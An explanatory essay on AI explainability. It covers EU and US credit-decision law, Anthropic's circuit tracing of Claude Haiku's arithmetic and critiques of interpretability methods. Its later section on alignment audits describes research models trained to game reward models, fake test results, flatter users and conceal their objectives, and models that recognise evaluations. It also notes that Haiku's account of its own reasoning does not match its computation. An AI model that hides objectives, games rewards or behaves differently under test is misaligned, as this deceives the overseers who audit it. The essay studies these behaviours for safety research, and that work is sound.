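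The same three researchers had also argued that counterfactual explanations could serve the main purposes of explanation under the GDPR, which they saw as helping people understand, contest and change decisions. Years later, the CJEU made a similar suggestion to the Vienna court.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and assessing people's creditworthiness. Three articles concern understanding, and each is meant to help a different person.

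Article 13 is about the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system, who must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Only Article 86 is about the person affected by the decision. If a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

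Article 86 covers some people whom the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output. It doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right, so someone in CK's position would mostly still rely on the GDPR. The AI Act might not cover CK's case at all, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a score with hand-picked equal weights could fall under that exclusion.

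These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment that postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the amendment was published on 24 July.

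The main reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The amendment does not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that an applicant can do little with Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without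 having to give anyone an explanation under this Act.

A customer has already tried to use Article 86. When a Bulgarian phone company sued him over unpaid bills, he argued that the article covered its automatic calculation of fees. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a Sofia court sent the CJEU 17 questions about the dispute in November 2024. The same court later sent a second request, which the CJEU rejected in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2025) for lack of sufficient information.

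### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

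The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. SHAP scores also depend on which reference group is chosen.

Suppose that in the invented example the reference with 65 points represents people who just passed, and the one with 43 represents all applicants. By one method the company would list moves, income and late payments, in that order, and by the other only moves. Both notices would presumably be lawful. The longer one would name the late payment as a reason, although the applicant would have scored 58 and still been refused if she had paid on time. Under American law, the reasons are the factors that counted against her,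 whether or not changing them would have changed the result.

Lenders that use machine learning have the same duty. In a 2022 circular quoted in Visbanking's *CFPB*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still disclose "the specific, principal reasons" for a refusal. In a footnote, the bureau added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In 2026, National Mortgage Professional described the duty similarly in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* and concluded that lenders have to understand how their algorithms work.

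The bureau changed Regulation B that year. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes that took effect in July 2026. None concerns refusal notices. One removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. An applicant can still find out why she was refused, but a group comparison like Amsterdam's now carries less weight under this rule.

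### Whether opacity keeps AI out of mortgages

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the inability to see inside AI models is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, such as mortgage assessments. He mostly used "interpretability" to mean mechanistic interpretability, and he announced that Anthropic would try to apply it commercially, especially in industries that place a high value on being able to explain decisions.

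The law does block some uses. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone cannot truthfully state the principal reasons, and under the bureau's circular it has no excuse for failing to do so. But American credit law and the GDPR are concerned with the explanation that the applicant receives, and neither requires anyone to see inside a model. Lenders may use machine learning if they can supply that explanation. Attribution scores might be good enough if the lender can show that they are accurate. Amodei named no lender that had given up on a model for this reason, so it is hard to say how often the law prevents lenders from using one.

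Research on model internals would not have helped CK much. As far as the judgment shows, the agency understood how its score was calculated, or could have, but did not want to reveal it. Most lenders do not need such research for ordinary applications either. These consist of tables of income, debts and payment records, and work by Rudin and by Caruana suggests that readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones on such data.

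The case for Amodei's suggestion is stronger when a large language model reads an applicant's bank statements and letters. This input has no short list of variables to change one at a time, and the model's account of its reasons may not match what it computed. If researchers could trace the computation, a lender could check whether irregular income affected the assessment, as its notice claimed, or whether the applicant's name did.

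Even with a full map of the model's internal steps, somebody would still have to write the notice, because the map would be the kind of detailed description that the CJEU thought no ordinary person could use. Reducing it to two or three reasons means deciding whom to compare the applicant with. The invented score required that decision too, even though its whole mechanism fits on one line.

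## Mechanistic reverse engineering of a language model's arithmetic

Researchers so far have only partial maps of what happens inside a language model. One of the best known, a very small-scale example of mechanistic interpretability, covers a simple addition problem. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published two papers on how its models compute their answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Both papers examine which internal computations cause Haiku to answer correctly, with 95, when it adds 36 and 59.

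### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons.

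One way to understand such a network is to find out what makes each neuron respond. This works for some neurons but seems to fail badly for others. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

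The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own pair of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C each give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If B and C are both present, the activations sum to (−1, 0), and the checks for B and C give only 0.5 each. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would be confused.

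A pattern of activations that seems to stand for something, like A, B or C here, is called a feature. If superposition is common, researchers have to find the features before they can study how those features interact.

### Building a replacement model

One tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. The Anthropic team used a variant called a transcoder. It reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

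loss = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × w × a)

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the transcoder's prediction ŷ is from the true output y. The second runs over all the features, where a is a feature's activation, w is the size of its effect on the output, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. λ sets the penalty for each active feature, much as λ in CORELS sets the penalty for each extra rule.

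The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Only about a hundred are active on a typical token, and many of those seem to represent something recognisable, such as a particular word, a mood or a number ending in 6.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which should be easier to study than the original. It makes mistakes, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, and they fix the attention layers to move information exactly as they did in the original. For that prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight.

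The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning program removes the less important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand.

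### Tracing 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows Haiku working out roughly how big the answer is and, separately, what its last digit is. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision, left out of this simplified version:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
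| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |
| Combine | 95 | 95 |

The rough estimate of 92 is slightly off, but the error doesn't change the answer, because the nearest number ending in 5 is still 95, three away. The next nearest, 85, is seven away.

The features in the second row work like entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like them. Before a feature applies its threshold, it adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Write g(x, y) for that total. Then

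g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is supposed to detect sums of 5, so that it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A single step therefore can't detect a sum in general. The model first has to recognise particular combinations and then pool them.

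The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text where the arithmetic is not explicit. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. It was also active in a list of references, on volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded around 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

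### Testing the graph

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it against Haiku itself. They flipped the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time, turning 5 into −5, for example, and recorded the effects on the other groups and on the answer. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the rough-size features for either number weakened the rough-size path and did not affect the last-digit path.

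If losing the 6 makes the model add 9 to itself, then losing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking such number patterns too seriously. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, but weaker evidence for any exact account of what happens within each.

Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the method holds features at altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied individual neurons instead of transcoder features and also found parallel rules of thumb about size and last digits, so the general picture does not depend on Anthropic's tools.

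### Haiku's own account of the sum

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

This explanation does not match how the model computed the answer. When the researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation, they found the same features for rough size and last digits as before. The explanation still works well for users because it is brief and gives a correct method that anyone who remembers school arithmetic can check.

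Haiku's inaccurate explanation need not have been deceptive, because nothing in training forces a model's explanation of a sum to match how it does the sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating the human-written explanations in its training data, and learns to do sums through the gradual adjustment of its parameters.

It would be hard to tell from Haiku's answers that this explanation is wrong. Carrying the 1 and combining two paths both give 95, so someone who believed the explanation would predict other sums correctly. Even a wrong answer might not reveal the problem. If the rough estimate fell to 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the result of forgetting to carry. A predictive score like the one Mayne and colleagues used could therefore miss the problem entirely.

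This gap hardly matters for a sum, but it could hide what decided a more important case, such as GPT-5.2's moral dilemma about a car. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Lindsey and colleagues caution that this written reasoning often misrepresents the internal process too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of interpretability methods, cites several studies with the same finding. A revised version adds work from 2026 on models that reason in activations instead of words, where the intermediate "thoughts" often did not cause the answers.

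### Who decides what counts as one part

The account of 36 + 59 is a claim of decomposability because it divides the computation into parts and gives each part a meaning. The pneumonia model was more straightforwardly decomposable, since people chose its input variables before training and doctors already understood variables such as age. Haiku's parts came from training a second network, and researchers named them afterwards by looking at what activated them.

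How Haiku is divided into parts depends partly on the settings of that second network, even when Haiku itself stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transcoder can represent the word "Dallas" with one feature for Texan cities, leaving an error of 0.3, or with two features, one for cities and one for Texas, leaving an error of 0.1. If training adds a penalty of 0.1 for each active feature, the totals are 0.4 and 0.3, so it favours two features. If the penalty is 0.3, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so it favours one.

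The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its size. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one, and some features in the larger one could be broken down into combinations of others. Barez and colleagues add that the features can differ between training runs that start from different random numbers. Marx and colleagues' worry that equally good models can disagree therefore also applies to equally good lists of features.

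People make the final groupings. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. In one example, where the model had to complete an acronym, they merged three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. In another, they put a feature in a group about Michael Jordan although it responded more strongly to "synergy". These choices are defensible for those prompts but would be odd for most others.

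Researchers often say that a good part should be monosemantic, meaning that it has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that they use at least five tests for this:

- The part responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
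- It plays one causal role in the model's computation.
- It can't be split into smaller parts.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" shows how these tests can conflict. It activates on star tables, company accounts and lists of references, so a reader who sorted the texts by subject would probably conclude that it fails the first test. But the feature plays the same role in all of them, and a short description covers it once somebody has noticed the hidden sums.

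The paper treats only two conditions as essential. The part must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". The other tests either provide evidence that a part is monosemantic or describe a property that makes the part easier for people to understand.

This is a sensible way to settle the argument, but researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the model's computation. One feature for numbers ending in 9 may be enough to explain why Haiku answers 95, but explaining why suppressing that feature gives 91 instead of 92 would probably require a finer division. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues more generally that researchers have to define their variables before they can study causes, and that no causal method will do this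 for them. It also argues that being able to reproduce how someone labelled the parts matters more than being able to rerun their code.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

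The replacement model is also a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest one they had built for a smaller, 18-layer model, and it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. That figure slightly understates how often the two agree, because the test left out the easy cases, where the original model was at least 80% confident. For a single prompt, adding error terms, which nobody can interpret, makes the outputs match exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

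The method's largest known gap is that it doesn't explain attention. The graph shows that information about 36 and 59 reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but it can't explain why the attention layers moved it there, because the method takes that movement as given. This omission may be minor for addition. In another of the team's examples, where Haiku had to find the opposite of "small", a crucial step worked by changing where the model directed its attention, and the graph could not show that step.

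A graph with gaps can still be right about what it includes, but it is much weaker evidence that something is absent. The claim that Haiku did not carry a 1 is partly a claim about absence, though it seems safe here because the interventions support the view that Haiku used a different method. A lender who used such a graph to argue that an applicant's name had played no part in a decision would have a weaker case, since the name might have acted through computation missing from the graph.

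### Patterns in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and gives an example. The researchers gave BERT, a well-known language model, random parameters instead of trained ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable. A simple classifier trained on the activations could also tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance, presumably because even a network with random parameters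 passes on some information about which words it received.

A standard statistical correction would remove most of the chance correlations, but other cases are harder to dismiss. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on random networks and found features that looked meaningful, and studies in which circuit-finding methods produced explanations of random networks. Finding convincing features in a trained network proves little if the same method also finds them in a network that has learned nothing.

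The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and check whether the trained network's result stands out. This need not take much computation. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised ones, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. In the paper's tests of this kind on simple classifiers like the one above, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably.

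This is a serious objection to any claim that rests on features looking meaningful, but it weakens the addition study less. A network with random parameters can't add 36 and 59, so an intervention couldn't change its answer from a correct 95 to 98. But Lindsey and colleagues also rely on their interpretation of each feature, and a comparison with random networks would show how easily such interpretations arise.

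### Several explanations for one behaviour

A method can pass that test without identifying a unique explanation. Suppose a network computes the last digit of a sum along two separate paths, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. One researcher finds the first path, shows that it gives the right digit without the second, and publishes it as the explanation. Another researcher does the same with the second path. Both paths are accurate and equally simple, and they have no parts in common.

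*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses the problem in statistical terms. For an explanation e, let

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where the questions include what would happen if someone altered part of the network, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L. If all the questions are about the intact network, the two single-path explanations tie, because both give the right digit. Switching off each path in turn reveals more. The network still gives the right digit each time, but each single-path explanation wrongly predicts a failure when its own path is off, so an explanation that includes both paths has a lower L than either.

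Real networks do contain backups of this kind. Researchers have switched off one component and seen others compensate, which they call the hydra effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether the field's standards guarantee a single explanation of a behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations, and many remained even after researchers kept only small, faithful circuits.

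Results can also vary from one input to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that a component's measured effect on a single input is highly variable, and that methods for finding circuits increase this variability. The Anthropic team partly guarded against this by plotting how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But the interventions that produced 98 and 91 used a single sum.

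Some philosophers and researchers think there is one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. They may be right, but a researcher would still need evidence that singles out the one true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

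### The audit of causal assumptions

Lin and Liu make a related complaint about how researchers report experiments. Researchers can observe that an intervention changes a model's answer. But to conclude that the altered part normally causes the answer, they must also assume, for example, that the intervention did not activate another path that usually plays no role. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions and want papers to list them, as economists usually do when they make causal claims.

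Makelov and colleagues altered what looked like the right direction in a network's activations, and the network's behaviour changed as they expected. Altering a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the experiment had not shown which direction the model relied on. Reversing Haiku's features could also have side effects, since the model would not normally have a strongly negative value for "ends in 6".

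Lin and Liu first examined ten papers to see how common the omission is. One was an earlier transcoder paper whose approach Ameisen and colleagues extended. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure of how well an explanation fits to support a causal claim, without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so with some caveats.

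Lin and Liu then had two people assess 30 papers. Again, none had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a measure of fit for the missing assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved the assessors' disagreements. But the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can hardly show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller audit is better evidence because it covered the main text, although a single person did it and Lin and Liu had picked the papers deliberately. It supports their claim that the habit exists in prominent work, but not any figure for the whole field.

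For papers that make no causal claims, Lin and Liu accept the argument that mechanistic interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causes if its tools work. But the addition study makes a causal claim, because "Haiku adds by combining a rough size with a last digit" describes what causes the answer.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Many of these difficulties begin with the decision to replace neurons with learned features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. He describes an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons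 interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. They had seen a feature for cars apparently spread across some neurons for dogs, and assumed that later neurons would recombine it. He now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. When he retrained the classifier with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions with less capacity had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

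He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of inputs a neuron responds to grows by small, reasonable steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

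Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by the essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the 90% depends on the threshold for a weak response and on what counts as a single thing.

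His colleagues published firmer evidence the following month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a newer Qwen model and found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of what individual neurons do, and another model used these to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

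Shone and Dunlap (2026) found some support for this view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its inputs are unrelated but its output is always the same, so whether it has one meaning again depends on whether one tests its inputs or its outputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where many layers share the same space, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much interference.

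If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, researchers could trace a sum like 36 + 59 without a replacement model, and the parts they identified would belong to the network itself. The other objections would still apply. Two different circuits could both account for the same answer, and researchers would still need to justify any claim about which one caused it.

Readable neurons may also be too numerous to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing a 2.9% increase in error each time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model could therefore be as decomposable as a smaller one but much further from simulatable, like the hospital readmission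 model with its 4,456 terms.

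## Interpretability as a search for a hidden objective

Alignment researchers most want interpretability to provide evidence of a model's objective when its behaviour may not reveal it. A chatbot that gives polite, accurate answers may be pursuing the user's interests, or only a high score from whatever graded it in training. An alignment audit is an attempt to find out which. Researchers hope mechanistic interpretability will give auditors evidence besides the model's own answers. An auditor who is looking for one particular problem doesn't have to follow every neuron.

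### A planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted the objective themselves so that they would know the right answer.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human raters. Reward models have flaws. If one gives higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, a chatbot trained on its scores will start adding chocolate even when nobody wants it. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described many such flaws as if scientists had discovered them. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, while the rest appeared only in the documents.

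The model went on to exploit the remaining flaws as well, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is the main evidence that it had an objective and not just a set of habits. The two groups of flaws were connected by the documents' claim that reward models favored the results. The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, so asking it directly was of little use.

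Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversational tricks. In one trick, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to conceal its objective when replying as the assistant, but the user message it writes may mention things that the assistant would deny.

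The result shows that an audit can work, but it provides little evidence about which method was responsible. Three teams had both the parameters and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much each helped. The training data were also unusually helpful because they contained the documents that had created the objective. A developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents to find.

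### Fifty-six more models

People who know the answer can't play the game again, which makes it hard to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered its users, one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results.

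Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some only with examples of evasive answers and others also with penalties for confessing.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

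| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They did well only when a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than chatting with the model.

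White-box tools, which read or alter activations, did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × (average on honest replies − average on dishonest replies)

where α sets the strength. Steering towards honesty ought to suit an audit, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on them.

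The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confessing. After the tougher training, the tools lowered it by between 3 and 4 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one success for sparse autoencoders in detail. The chat-only agent failed to detect a model's scepticism of AI regulation in 15 of 16 attempts. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. The researchers had used this model while designing their tools, so the example is slightly favourable to them.

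In another case, the autoencoder produced a good clue but the agent missed it. On the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. Kaur and colleagues had seen something similar when data scientists misread the graphs of additive models. The white-box tools' poor results may therefore be partly due to the agent, a fairly small model, and a better agent might learn more from the same outputs.

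### How a planted behaviour differs from a natural one

Real auditors don't know that there is exactly one thing to find, and they can't submit ten guesses to be graded. The planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. Each came from a short period of extra training on a single theme, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training leaves readable traces in a few of the model's activations. An objective that developed slowly throughout training could be spread much more widely.

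*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study that flaw. The paper planted biases in models and measured how readily each model stated its bias. This correlated at 0.79 with how often an auditing agent found the bias by black-box methods. A high score for black-box tools may therefore reflect how readily the test models state their biases as much as how good the tools are. A model that had learned to hide an objective because hiding it was rewarded would presumably state it much less readily.

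The objective that Marks and colleagues planted is somewhat closer to the real worry than most of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, because it carried over to flaws that training had never rewarded. But the model had been trained on a description of that objective. An objective that arose naturally might never have been written down, and people might have no word for it.

### Internal evidence about a released model

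Anthropic now includes analyses of model internals in its system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places this analysis under the heading of how reliable the alignment assessment is. That placement makes sense because most of the assessment rests on behaviour in simulated situations, which a model may recognise as tests. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may not be enough to tell whether the model has recognised a test.

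The next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, quantified this. A critic on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), describes the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

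Anthropic acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested reduces confidence in its safety. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test. If it would have refused a harmful request anyway, the suspicion hardly matters, but if it would have complied, the whole audit is in doubt.

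The figure also depends on the readings being right, and nobody knows the correct answers for a released model as Sheshadri and colleagues did for their models. Anthropic raised its overall estimate of catastrophic alignment risk for Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low" because of evidence from outside the network, namely recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### DeepMind's comparison with simpler methods

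By 2025 many mechanistic interpretability researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. In March of that year the DeepMind team announced that it was giving this work a lower priority. In a post explaining the decision, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the features in a sparse autoencoder are close to the concepts a model really uses, they should already be useful for something that is hard to do without them.

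The team chose the task of recognising harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which works like the toy credit formula but takes the network's activations as its inputs. The other probes used the same kind of formula, with between one and a few dozen features from a sparse autoencoder as inputs. The team expected these probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a formula with few inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

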